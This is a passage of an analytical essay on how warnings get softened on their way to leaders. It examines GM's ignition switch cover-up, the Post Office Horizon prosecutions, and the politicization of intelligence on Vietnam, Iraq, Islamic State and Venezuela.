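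GM's early public claims about the shutoffs seem to have been sincere, but the company did not correct them as it learned more. In June 2005 GM told a newspaper that it did not consider the accidental shutoffs a safety issue. Two safety executives had just switched off a Cobalt with a knee while driving, and they seem to have believed the statement. By spring 2012 GM's safety director knew that the shutoffs could disable the airbags, but the company let the 2005 statement stand. Nobody had told the dealers, who sold about 800 used cars with the faulty switch under a "certified" label that covered the ignition. The dealers believed this false claim, but people at GM knew enough to correct it. In 2014 GM paid the maximum civil penalty to settle with NHTSA over its late report of the defect.

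### Nods, salutes and words to avoid

"The Cobalt ignition switch passed through an astonishing number of committees," Valukas wrote in a passage quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), but he could not identify who had made the decisions. Witnesses had names for the habits that made this possible. Time quotes Barra's description of the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and leaves with no intention of carrying it out. In the "GM salute", people cross their arms and point at others to show that the responsibility belongs to those others.

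A 2008 GM presentation suggested that employees write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", according to the World Socialist Web Site (2014). The law requires carmakers to notify NHTSA of a "defect", so avoiding the word made a problem look less like something GM had to report. The site also quotes Valukas on an employee who was reluctant to press safety issues because he thought the company had pushed out his predecessor for doing so.

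These accounts fit the chronology, but they came from people explaining a scandal afterwards. The description of the nod came from Barra, who as chief executive had some interest in attributing the failure to habits that everyone shared. She also told staff to contact her directly if their supervisors did not act on a safety problem.

### Whether the top executives knew

Valukas found no deliberate cover-up and concluded that Barra and Millikin had not known about the defect in time to act. Insurance Journal (2014) reported his finding that top officials, including Barra, "knew few details" about the switches. GM dismissed 15 employees, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior product liability lawyer.

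Whether the warning reached GM's top executives depends on who counts as one. In May 2012 a vice president chaired a meeting at which an engineer identified the switch as the cause of the airbag failures. The vice president asked for more scientific study. In December 2013 three vice presidents had the power to order a recall, and their committee also asked for further study. The warning had reached executives well above the engineers, but the facts GM admitted do not show that it reached the chief executive or the general counsel.

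Evidence that they were told might also not exist. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* reports that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to. Valukas collected more than 41 million documents, but these may not record what was said at those meetings. The lack of criminal charges against individuals doesn't settle whether they were told either, because Congress has set no criminal penalty for simply failing to report a known safety defect.

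### The inquiry that GM paid for

Valukas was chairman of Jenner & Block, a law firm that already worked for GM, and he reported to GM's board. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called his report "little more than an elaborate whitewash" that blamed engineers, lawyers and middle managers. It complained that he had interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weaker of two plungers, and that he had ignored 2,004 reports of deaths and injuries that GM had sent NHTSA about the recalled models. In a letter to Valukas, the group called his report a corporate defense against criminal charges and said he had left out documents showing that GM's highest management considered stalling to be a safety defect (Center for Auto Safety, 2014). Such documents would undermine the "customer convenience" label, but would not show that those managers knew about this switch.

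Valukas replied that nobody accused GM of failing to file the death and injury reports, and that routine reporting was not his subject. His reply leaves open whether anyone at GM had looked through the reports for a pattern. He defended his method before the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), saying that GM had given him unrestricted access to witnesses and documents. His team interviewed more than 230 people, searched top executives' hard drives and checked witnesses' statements against the records. He left it to government officials and the courts to judge witnesses' credibility and whether anyone had broken the law.

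Others gave his chronology some support. Fred Upton, who chaired a House committee investigating the recall, said that the committee's inquiry "tracks with" the findings (Upton (2014), *Opening Statement of the Honorable Fred Upton*). NHTSA's failure also gave some credibility to the idea that GM's staff were incompetent. The regulator missed the ignition switch problem even after a report it had commissioned explained it, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*.

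But Valukas's conclusion that there had been no cover-up looked weaker after GM's settlement 15 months later, in 2015. He had already reported that the word "stall" disappeared from the bulletin. In the settlement, GM admitted that a manager had removed it deliberately to avoid NHTSA's attention, and that staff had taken "affirmative steps" to keep the switch outside the normal recall process. Prosecutors accused the company of a scheme to conceal the defect.

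The settlement was weaker evidence of what the leaders knew, because GM negotiated it and prosecutors addressed the agreement to Valukas as one of GM's attorneys. The prosecutors praised the company's "swift and robust" internal investigation and its willingness to share privileged material, which an outside investigator might not have obtained so quickly. But a law firm that investigates a client and then represents it in the criminal case has a reason to prefer an account that clears the client's leaders, even if its lawyers are scrupulous.

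A finding that leaders did not know about a problem also does not explain why. McCaskill called the Valukas report "thorough and damning", but could not understand how Millikin had kept his job after his department's failure. She wanted to ask him "what he knew and why he didn't know it". Directors also seem to have been uninformed. According to a Wall Street Journal story that Huddleston (2014) summarized, they had never received internal reports on the switches, and the board hired another law firm to examine how GM had shared information about defects.

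## The Post Office Horizon inquiry and the claim that the software was robust

People at the Post Office, the state-owned company behind Britain's post office branches, learned to call its Horizon accounting software "robust", much as General Motors staff learned to avoid the word "defect". The description passed from engineers to lawyers, press officers, directors, ministers and courts. Horizon had faults that made money seem to be missing from branches, and hundreds of branch workers were convicted over losses that had never happened.

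### How a software fault became a criminal charge

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999 and finished by early 2002. Fujitsu supplied it through a company first called ICL Pathway. Sub-postmasters, who are self-employed contractors, run most branches. Horizon recorded their transactions and calculated how much cash each branch should hold.

Suppose a clerk pays a customer £500 from the till and the software loses the record. Horizon's cash total still includes the £500, so at the next count the branch seems £500 short. The sub-postmaster cannot easily tell this from theft by an assistant, and the Post Office held sub-postmasters liable either way. Some who could not explain a shortfall signed accounts that hid it, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

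From 2000 until the autumn of 2013, the Post Office prosecuted people in England and Wales based on Horizon data, according to the *Introduction* (2025) to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report. More than 700 branch managers were convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. Thousands more were held responsible for losses that did not exist.

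### What the courts needed to hear

Simon Clarke, a barrister at Cartwright King, a law firm that prosecuted for the Post Office, wrote in a legal opinion of 15 July 2013 that Horizon had to be "demonstrably robust" because nearly every prosecution relied on its data (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Advice on the Use of Expert Evidence*, 2025). If a defendant blamed Horizon, the prosecution usually answered with an expert's statement. If the complaint was general, the expert would state that the system was generally free from error and protected against it. If it was specific, he would state that he had considered it and found no proper foundation for it. Clarke does not mention the possibility that the expert might find the defendant was right, which in principle would have ended the case.

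Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had worked on Horizon since 1996, wrote many of these statements. Clarke read six, dated October 2012 to April 2013. Most ended with Jenkins's belief that Horizon "will accurately record all data that is submitted to it". They also described checks that would raise an alert if a bug occurred, but did not mention that any bug had occurred. Clarke thought this would lead a reader to conclude that there were none.

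Other statements relied on older reassurance. In one discussed at a hearing of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023), Keith Baines cited the formal process by which the Post Office had accepted Horizon before allowing its wide use. A test the software had passed years earlier thus served as evidence about a particular branch's losses.

Defendants also faced a legal presumption that computer evidence is accurate. BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, wants the government to review this presumption. Defendants needed evidence of faults to challenge it, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. When lawyers for Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster, asked for Horizon data covering the period of her alleged theft, the prosecution refused. RollOnFriday, a legal news site, reported that the prosecution's barrister later conceded to the inquiry that this was "the wrong approach".

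### Known errors and remote access at Fujitsu

Some Fujitsu employees discovered before the rollout that Horizon could show losses that were not real. According to Mitra's *A spotlight on... the Post Office Horizon Scandal*, Jason Coyne, a computer expert who later gave evidence for the sub-postmasters, first spotted errors in 2003.

In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office finance manager, wrote a memo to senior colleagues setting out reasons to trust Horizon. One was that the system had no "backdoors" through which anybody outside a branch could enter data. Ismay told the inquiry that his managing director had asked him for reasons to be reassured, not for a balanced review. Readers could easily mistake the resulting memo for an investigation.

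Weeks later, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a bug that had made some branches' accounts wrong. The meeting notes became evidence in the High Court in 2019. One possible remedy was for Fujitsu to write a correcting entry into a branch's accounts itself, which, according to the notes, could raise questions about tampering. The notes also listed the risks if the bug became widely known, including that branches would lose confidence in Horizon and that it might affect current legal cases. Those present had therefore heard about both the bug and a kind of remote access, and discussed them as threats to the system's reputation.

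The warning was passed on only as far as necessary. Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, later reported that this bug had affected 62 branches. Yet when Post Office executives telephoned Cartwright King about bugs in June 2013, the company's own head of criminal litigation had not known of any and could not say who had. None of these documents shows that the board received an account of the 2010 meeting.

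### Second Sight and the word "systemic"

The Post Office had hired Second Sight in 2012, after members of Parliament took up the sub-postmasters' complaints. Second Sight's interim report of 8 July 2013 described two defects in Horizon Online, the version in use since 2010. The second first appeared in 2011 and affected 14 branches. The Post Office learned of it only a year later, when a sub-postmaster reported an unexplained shortfall. Investigators could not find the cause, so the Post Office wrote off the money. Fujitsu found the bug in early 2013.

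The report also contained a sentence that suited the Post Office: "We have so far found no evidence of system wide (systemic) problems". Jo Swinson, the minister responsible for the Post Office, relied on this conclusion when she answered questions in the House of Commons the next day.

The two bugs affected 76 of nearly 12,000 branches, so the sentence may have fairly described what the accountants had found. But it could not show whether a particular sub-postmaster had stolen anything. Suppose a fault creates a false shortfall in 76 branches and somebody steals from another 60. No money has been stolen from 76 of the 136 branches with a shortfall, or 56%, even though the fault affects less than 1% of the network. Nobody knows how many real thefts there were, but a prosecutor who looks only at branches with shortfalls will find the fault in a far larger share of them than in the network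 as a whole.

The sentence also lost its qualification as people repeated it. Clarke (2024), in *First Witness Statement of Simon Clarke*, quoted it in full at one point but elsewhere recalled that the report had found "no systemic problems". That version dropped "so far" and turned a failure to find evidence of problems into a finding that there were none. In July 2013, partly because of this sentence, Clarke advised against giving the report to the defence in the case of Lynette Hutchings, a convicted sub-postmaster. Brian Altman, a senior barrister whom the Post Office had asked to check the review of old cases, disagreed, and the review team then disclosed the report. Clarke now says that he too would advise disclosure.

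Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, asked her husband for a less emotive word for computer bugs and passed on his answer, "exception or anomaly". Her communications director warned her by email that a public offer to re-examine cases going back years would make front-page news, and she replied that she would follow his advice. Vennells told the inquiry that she did not recall deciding against a wider review for that reason.

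The board discussed Second Sight's report on 16 July. Susan Crichton, the general counsel, told the inquiry that she had come to present it but sat outside while Vennells did so. The directors therefore knew that an outside firm had found bugs, but the executive best placed to explain what the bugs meant for past convictions was not there to answer questions.

### Simon Clarke's advice on the expert witness

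The day before that meeting, Clarke had signed his opinion on Jenkins. It followed a telephone call on 28 June, in which Jenkins said that he was the person who had told Second Sight about the two bugs. What people heard about the same two bugs had depended on who they were:

| Audience | What it heard about the bugs |
|---|---|
| Courts, October 2012 to April 2013 | Horizon has checks to catch bugs; no mention of any found |
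| Second Sight, in the year before its report | Two defects, affecting 76 branches |
| Cartwright King, from Post Office executives, 27 June 2013 | Some staff had known of bugs affecting up to 30 branches |
| Clarke, from Jenkins, 28 June 2013 | Two bugs, one of them repaired; Horizon's integrity intact |

An expert witness must tell the court about anything that casts doubt on his opinion, whether or not the defence asks. Clarke concluded that Jenkins had breached this duty, that his credibility was "fatally undermined", and that the Post Office should never use him as an expert again. He did not examine why the breach had happened. RollOnFriday noted that Jenkins had never received a written document setting out an expert's obligations, although his statements said that his role was to assist the court. Clarke's colleague Martin Smith suspected that information inside Fujitsu was not reaching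 Jenkins, while Clarke came to think the omission deliberate. No official finding has settled the reason for the omission.

The 14-page opinion was blunt. *The first Clarke Advice*, a page on the journalist Nick Wallis's website Post Office Scandal, reports that it went to the Post Office's in-house lawyers and that Crichton had it on 15 July. Excerpts on the page suggest that Neil McCausland, a non-executive director, never heard of it. The company stopped taking Horizon cases to court, as Clarke had advised, but did not change its public position on Horizon.

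Clarke blamed much of the trouble on departments that worked in "silos" and did not tell one another about faults. In July 2013 he persuaded the Post Office to hold a weekly call at which staff would report every Horizon problem, with minutes for anyone who needed them. In *The Duty to Record and Retain Material*, written on 2 August 2013 (Clarke, 2022), he explained that a future expert witness could then find all the defects and complaints in one place.

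Clarke wrote that opinion in a hurry because he had just heard that a senior manager had told staff not to type up the minutes and to destroy earlier ones. The reasoning, as he heard it, was that the Post Office would not have to disclose anything that had not been minuted. Clarke did not witness the instruction, and the inquiry has published no finding on it. He also heard that his warning sat in a lawyer's desk drawer for some time before it reached the general counsel.

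Even Clarke did not yet think that Horizon was unreliable. He told the inquiry that the Post Office kept reassuring him and that he saw the problem as one discredited witness. That September he wrote that no prosecution had ended because of errors in Horizon. This was accurate, since the cases had ended for lack of an expert to vouch for the system, but it could reassure anyone who didn't ask why there was no expert.

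Clarke's review of old cases went back only to January 2010, when Horizon Online was introduced. Altman called this date "logical, proportionate and practicable". Clarke's reasons for it included cost and an audit that had balanced the branches before the change. He also assumed that the older software was sound. The Post Office Project, a research site run by legal academics, argued that he had overlooked plainly relevant reasons to go back further.

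### Reviews with few readers, 2014 to 2016

In 2014 the Post Office asked Deloitte to review the documents that described Horizon's controls, without testing the software. One of Deloitte's many technical observations was that a procedure called a "balancing transaction" let Fujitsu add entries to a branch's accounts centrally without the sub-postmaster's approval. This was the observation that mattered most to convicted sub-postmasters. Deloitte's full report went to a small group of managers and lawyers, and it prepared a shorter briefing for the board.

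The search for a new expert also failed to produce an independent assessment of Horizon. Clarke recommended a team from Imperial College London, but wrote in July 2014 that some people at the Post Office seemed to be trying to narrow the team's work and steer it in convenient directions. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight and closed the mediation scheme it had set up for sub-postmasters, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

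Chris Aujard, who succeeded Crichton as general counsel, testified that the board and one of its subcommittees had very much directed the company's actions on mediation (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *2 May 2024*, 2024).

In 2016 the barrister Jonathan Swift reviewed the company's handling of the complaints for its new chair, Tim Parker, at a minister's request. Swift highlighted Deloitte's observation about balancing transactions and recommended further work on it. Parker did not give the report to his fellow directors, and the minister received a letter summarizing it. Parker told the inquiry that the legal department had advised him to restrict the report to keep it confidential, and accepted that he had been wrong to withhold it from the board. Jane MacLeod, who headed the legal department from 2015 to 2019, gave the inquiry a written statement but declined to give oral evidence. The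 solicitors' regulator has since referred her to a disciplinary tribunal for allegedly failing to co-operate fully.

By then the claim that Horizon was robust was shaping what staff could usefully report. To collect money from branches and defend old convictions, the Post Office needed the system to be robust. Anyone who reported a bug also cast doubt on those cases, so it was easier to describe the bug as rare or already fixed, which was often true. When a senior person asked whether Horizon was reliable, staff could answer with earlier assurances that were based on the assumption that it was.

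### The High Court and the inquiry

In 2019 a court examined the question in a case brought by about 555 sub-postmasters, which the Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting. The two sides had agreed that the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, should decide, among other questions, how far Horizon was "robust" and extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls. He ruled that December that the original system was "not remotely robust", that bugs had caused false shortfalls in both versions, and that Fujitsu could change branch data without a sub-postmaster knowing. He thought the version in use from 2017 was far more robust.

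Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has chaired the public inquiry. Volume 1 of his final report, published on 8 July 2025, is mainly about the harm to victims and their compensation, but its introduction contains his most direct finding so far on what people knew. He found that some Post Office staff, both senior and junior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could create false losses. The company nonetheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" throughout its use of that system. He also found that a number of Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew Horizon Online could create false losses.

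Williams did not name who knew and who should have known. Someone who should have known may have received a softened report and never asked for the original. In a statement on the same day, the Post Office (2025) apologized and admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters". Postmasters had been reporting the fault from outside the hierarchy since shortly after the rollout. Managers could not completely filter out these warnings, but the company treated them as excuses from people who owed it money.

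### Whether Paula Vennells was told

Vennells told the inquiry in May 2024 that she had been too trusting and that others had known more than they told her, but she did not claim that colleagues had conspired to withhold information from her. Some documents support her account. Clarke, who had no reason to protect her, also found that departments did not share what they knew, and the head of criminal litigation had been unaware of the bugs. Clarke's opinion, the strongest warning, went to lawyers. Vennells said she had not read it at the time, though she knew of a problem with the expert.

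Other documents are harder to reconcile with the idea that nobody told the chief executive. She knew from July 2013 that Horizon had bugs. In January 2015, while preparing to appear before a committee of MPs, she emailed colleagues to ask whether anybody could get into Horizon remotely, and noted that she had been told it was possible. "What is the true answer?" she wrote, adding that she hoped it was not possible and that she needed to be able to say so.

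Vennells was really trying to find out, but her email also made clear to her colleagues which answer she wanted. This was more than Prendergast's yes-men needed, since they required only a clue to what the manager thought. At the hearing, Vennells told the MPs that the Post Office had found no evidence of miscarriages of justice. Its lawyers had received Clarke's opinion 18 months earlier.

The documents best fit the second of the four possible states of a leader who makes a false claim, in which she hears the warning in softened form. They do not prove that she knew her statement to MPs was false, but they show that she knew enough to ask for the underlying reports. She could also have obtained a lawyer's summary of the Clarke opinion by asking for one. It is for Williams to decide whether she is to blame for not asking, and he has published no finding about her.

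The inquiry took oral evidence from 298 witnesses over 226 days (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, announced on 8 July 2026 that he would publish the remaining five volumes together and was "still some months away" from finishing (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). He had sent warning letters to people and institutions he expected to criticize in Volumes 2 and 3, who may reply before he settles the wording. UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, citing the BBC, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

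The police investigation, Operation Olympos, was focusing on 15 suspects in late 2026, Rowe reported. Officers had interviewed 12 of them under caution and had more than 50 people of interest in all. They were still preparing files for prosecutors, who would decide on any charges, and planned to set out a timetable once Williams had published his report.

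## Intelligence reports reshaped for policymakers

Post Office staff had reason to play down bad news about Horizon, because their leaders wanted to hear that it worked. American commanders in Vietnam similarly wanted a low count of enemy fighters in 1967. But leaders sometimes want to hear that a danger is greater than it is. In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration wanted strong evidence that Iraq had banned weapons. Both the commanders and the administration largely got what they wanted in official intelligence estimates.

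### How a policymaker's wishes get into a report

The political scientist Joshua Rovner defines politicization as the manipulation of intelligence estimates to reflect policy preferences. In *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, Rovner (2008) distinguishes direct from indirect politicization. Direct politicization means intervening to change a particular conclusion, often with promises or threats.

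One near example is a 1963 US intelligence estimate on Vietnam. The February draft described "very great weaknesses" in South Vietnam's war effort. John McCone, the director of the CIA, sent it back and told the drafters to ask senior policymakers for their views. The April version said that "Communist progress has been blunted". According to Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, McCone later told President Kennedy that the estimate had "indicated we could win". By November the situation was much worse. Ford had worked in the office that produced the estimate, and he acknowledged that his involvement was a risk to his scholarship.

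Indirect politicization works through hints, since analysts, like Prendergast's yes-men, need only a clue to what their superiors think to give them the answer they want. In September 1967 Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, asked the CIA for a list of only positive developments in Vietnam. Richard Helms, by then the CIA's director, sent one with a note protesting that it did not give a true picture of the war. Rostow removed the note before giving the list to Johnson, according to George Allen, a CIA analyst whom Ford cites.

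Rostow's removal of the note was also selective use, in which policymakers pass on only some parts of a report without changing its judgments. Rovner treats this as a form of neglect. Selective use is easy when several agencies study the same question, because leaders can usually find one that agrees with them.

Rovner argues that leaders risk a scandal by pressing analysts, instead of ignoring them, because they need allies in public. Intelligence agencies have secret information, so their support is unusually persuasive when a government has committed itself to a disputed policy. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, adds a psychological reason in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*. Presidents make decisions that lead to deaths, and they sleep better if one option seems clearly best. Both needs favor a confident answer over an accurate but uncertain one. Rovner told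 SMU, his university, that politicization leads analysts to present findings with unrealistic confidence, even when the information is patchy.

### The count of enemy forces in Vietnam

By 1967 the Johnson administration was promising to win a war of attrition. It said American forces would soon reach a "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose fighters faster than it could replace them. The claim depended on how many fighters the enemy had.

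The US military command in Saigon put total enemy strength at about 292,000. Its figure for irregulars, such as part-time guerrillas and village militia, had barely changed in years, and Allen traced it to a guess his own team had made in 1962. CIA analysts who studied captured documents thought the total was about 500,000, and one of them, Sam Adams, argued for 600,000.

| Count | Total | Treatment of irregulars |
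|---|---|---|
| Military command, May 1967 | 292,000 | Included at the old figure |
| CIA, May 1967 | About 500,000, perhaps more | Included at a much higher figure |
| Military command's private figure, August 1967 | 420,000–431,000 | Included village self-defense forces |
| Compromise in Saigon, September 1967 | 249,000 | No figure given for self-defense forces |
| Final estimate, November 1967 | 188,000–208,000 | Included guerrillas, but not self-defense forces |

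The command's own officers knew the old total was doubtful. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who was responsible for the count, told Allen that he agreed with the CIA's estimate of 500,000 but that "our hands are tied; this is a command position". In August General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, proposed leaving the self-defense forces out of the count. He explained that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a figure above 420,000.

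Helms wanted one agreed number, so he sent his special assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon in September. Carver reported that the officers there were "stonewalling, obviously under orders" to stay below 300,000. According to Allen, Robert Komer, a close Johnson aide who ran the pacification program, told Carver over dinner that the true figure was beside the point. After three days Carver accepted a compromise close to the military's position.

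Participants disagree about whether Helms ordered Carver to give in. Komer and Adams said he did, while Carver said he had proposed the deal himself. Helms recalled no such order, but said Carver already knew that Helms thought the agencies had to agree and the particular figures didn't matter. Carver may have acted on that knowledge without needing an order.

The final estimate gave the low total in its opening conclusions and included further on an admission that the enemy's whole organization was "considerably greater". Rovner points out that the CIA would normally have added a footnote recording its disagreement, but did not. The military command then told reporters that enemy strength had fallen, without mentioning the dispute.

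The compromise had some justification. R. Jack Smith, then head of the CIA's analysts, called the evidence for the higher total "spongy" and thought insisting on it would have been dishonest. People could also reasonably disagree about whether a villager who set traps at night belonged in the same count as a soldier. James Wirtz, a political scientist, has argued that disagreement over such definitions drove the dispute. The historian Edwin Moïse calls this a misunderstanding, and the officers' statements support him. Daniel Graham, who had defended the command's figure in Saigon, later told Allen that "of course" he had not believed it.

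The enemy launched the Tet Offensive on 30 January 1968 and attacked 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals within two days. In March a general told a panel of President Johnson's senior advisers that the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat. Arthur Goldberg, a jurist and diplomat on the panel, compared the claimed casualties with the official count of enemy troops and asked who the United States was still fighting.

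The low count was only one reason for the surprise. In December the CIA's staff in Saigon had warned that a coming enemy campaign would probably decide the direction of the war. Carver forwarded the warning to Rostow but noted that it was not the CIA's considered view. Analysts at headquarters expected the enemy to keep fighting a slow war. Ford describes no policymaker who told them to think so, so they seem to have sincerely misjudged the enemy. Johnson and Rostow later cited the Saigon warning as proof that they had known an offensive was coming.

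Johnson also knew about the dispute over the count. Helms wrote that the president could have recited each side's arguments from memory. Moïse's main objection to a 1982 CBS documentary that accused the military of manipulating the count was that it let viewers believe the White House had been deceived. General William Westmoreland, who had commanded US forces in Vietnam, sued CBS over the program and later dropped the case. The officers' distortion had misled the public, Congress and many officials, but the president knew that his agencies disagreed and let the lower figure support his case for the war.

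### The two versions of the Iraq estimate

In September 2002, US senators asked for a formal estimate of Iraq's weapons before they voted on war. Intelligence agencies produced a classified one in under three weeks. Three days later, on 4 October, the CIA released a public paper on the same subject, and the following week Congress authorized the use of force.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
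|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, with "little specific information" about the stockpile | Probably a few hundred tons, without the admission |
| Biological weapons program | "We judge" that all its key parts are active | All its key parts are active |
| Targets of biological weapons | Ways of delivering them | The same, plus potential use against the US homeland |
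| Drones | Air Force intelligence disagrees that their main purpose is to spread germs or chemicals | "Most analysts" think one is probably for germs; no account of the Air Force's view |
| Nuclear program | The State Department's intelligence bureau sees no compelling case that Iraq has restarted a full program | "Most analysts" think it has; the bureau is not named |
| Aluminum tubes | The Energy Department and the State Department's bureau think they are probably not for nuclear use | "Some" think they are for conventional weapons; neither is named |

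The public paper still showed that experts disagreed about the tubes, but not which experts, which was an important omission. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, and in 2001 the United States helped intercept a shipment. CIA analysts thought the tubes were rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. They argued that the metal was too strong, and the specifications too exact, for ordinary rockets.

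The government's leading centrifuge experts, who worked at the Energy Department, pointed out that the aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy had the same 81-millimeter diameter as a rocket it already made, and that it had bought similar tubes for that rocket before. The walls were also much thicker than a good centrifuge rotor needs. According to the public paper, "most" specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but this was a count of agencies or analysts, and the Energy Department's experts were in the minority.

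The Energy Department nevertheless agreed, based on other evidence, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. Readers could therefore see that a large majority of agencies supported the conclusion without learning that one of them rejected the main evidence for it.

Officials had already gone further in public. On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said on CNN that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Two years later she said that she had known there was a dispute but not what it was about. If so, the warning had reached her without the details, and she could have asked for them. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, but then argued that they were for centrifuges, a theory his own department's analysts had rejected. After the invasion,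 the American-led search for Iraq's weapons found no stockpiles and concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

The classified estimate was more cautious than the public version, but it was still wrong. Restoring every hedge would have made the public version more honest without correcting its main conclusions. Investigators therefore also asked whether political pressure had shaped the classified judgments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) notes that the change from earlier assessments to the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

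### What four inquiries found about pressure

| Inquiry | Evidence | Finding on pressure |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate Intelligence Committee, 2004 | Interviews with more than 200 people, and classified intelligence | No evidence that officials tried to make analysts change their judgments on weapons |
| Butler review, UK, 2004 | Intelligence papers and private testimony | No deliberate distortion, but the government's wish for a persuasive public dossier put its assessment staff under strain |
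| Robb-Silberman commission, US, 2005 | Interviews and classified files, but no authority to examine how policymakers used intelligence | No analyst altered a judgment under political pressure, but the climate did not encourage doubt |
| Chilcot inquiry, UK, 2016 | About 150,000 documents and more than 150 witnesses | No improper influence by the prime minister's office on the dossier's text |

None of the four inquiries found that leaders had ordered analysts to change their minds. They differed mainly over subtler influence, which the Butler review and the Robb-Silberman commission acknowledged more openly. Several Democrats on the Senate committee thought the committee's conclusion understated the pressure analysts had felt.

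Threats are more likely than hints to come out in testimony. Analysts who say they changed their views to please the White House are admitting a serious professional failure, and those who absorbed the prevailing view may not know they did. *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence* (2014) summarizes Rovner's view that pressure from the Bush administration contributed to the flawed intelligence and that the inquiries in both countries were fundamentally wrong about what happened.

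Jervis reviewed the Senate, Butler and Robb-Silberman reports in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) and put more of the blame on the analysts' own reasoning. Iraq had hidden weapons programs before, so its secrecy naturally looked like a sign that it was doing so again. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had such weapons.

Jervis's best evidence is that the CIA would not confirm that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, despite plain pressure from the administration to do so. Jami Miscik, who headed the CIA's analysts, reportedly threatened to resign unless the White House stopped pressing her for proof. In a reply quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, Jervis argued that if politicization explained the assessments, they would have moved towards the administration's view on this subject too.

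Pressure could still have had more effect on judgments about weapons, because analysts already half agreed with the policymakers and only had to drop a few doubts. Jervis himself accepted that there had been "politicization late in the day". His critic in The New York Review of Books replied that the late stage is what matters, because leaders use the final estimate, not the drafts. The evidence on the aluminum tubes fits both arguments. CIA analysts had favored the centrifuge theory since 2001, before the campaign for war, but only the public version of the estimate left out the names of the experts who rejected it.

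The inquiries were more critical of how leaders presented the intelligence. The Senate committee blamed the intelligence agencies for removing caveats from the public paper. In Britain, the Butler review found that the September 2002 dossier had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence without making those limits clear. Prime Minister Tony Blair had written in its foreword that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Chilcot inquiry found that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt. It did not conclude that Blair disbelieved what he wrote, so he may have been sincere.

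### Reports on Islamic State at US Central Command

US Central Command runs American military operations in the Middle East. In 2015 about 50 of its intelligence analysts reportedly complained that senior officials had changed their assessments of Islamic State and al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. The changes reportedly made the American campaign look more successful. War on the Rocks observed that the pressure seemed to come from the command's own intelligence managers, not directly from policymakers. If so, the case is closer to the softening by middle managers at General Motors than to McCone's order in 1963.

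A Joint Task Force of House Republicans published its conclusions while the Pentagon's inspector general was still investigating. It found that management changes from mid-2014 had led the command to issue reports inconsistent with the judgments of many of its senior career analysts. Mike Pompeo, a member of the task force, went further in a statement quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Pentagon Report*, saying that the command's most senior intelligence leaders had "manipulated" reports to play down the threat.

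The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) did not substantiate the allegation that senior officials had falsified intelligence. The inspector general assigned 30 employees to the case, and they held more than 150 interviews with 120 witnesses (Cronk, *DoD Investigation Finds No Evidence of False Intelligence Reporting*). The investigators also did not find "systematic distortion", although half of the 82 analysts they interviewed believed it had occurred (International Business Times, *US War Against ISIS*, 2017).

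The analysts' belief deserves some weight because they knew what they had written and what their managers had sent on. But it does not prove distortion, since managers are supposed to edit drafts and an analyst may see politics in an ordinary request for evidence. Still, managers can slant reports without falsifying anything, for example by asking for more proof of setbacks than of successes. Many of Dibble's student messengers did much the same when they double-checked low test scores more often than high ones.

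The inspector general's findings partly explain why so many analysts suspected their managers. Investigators found poor communication, too little feedback and unclear policies, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, and concluded that the reports "could have, should have, been better". General Joseph Votel, who led the command by then, said he was acting on the recommendations (Garamone, in *DoD Investigation Clears Central Command Intelligence Leaders*).

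### The removals of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to deport alleged members of the gang Tren de Aragua. He claimed that Venezuela's government was directing the gang. On 7 April the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the joint judgments of US intelligence agencies, concluded that the government was probably not directing the gang's activities in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

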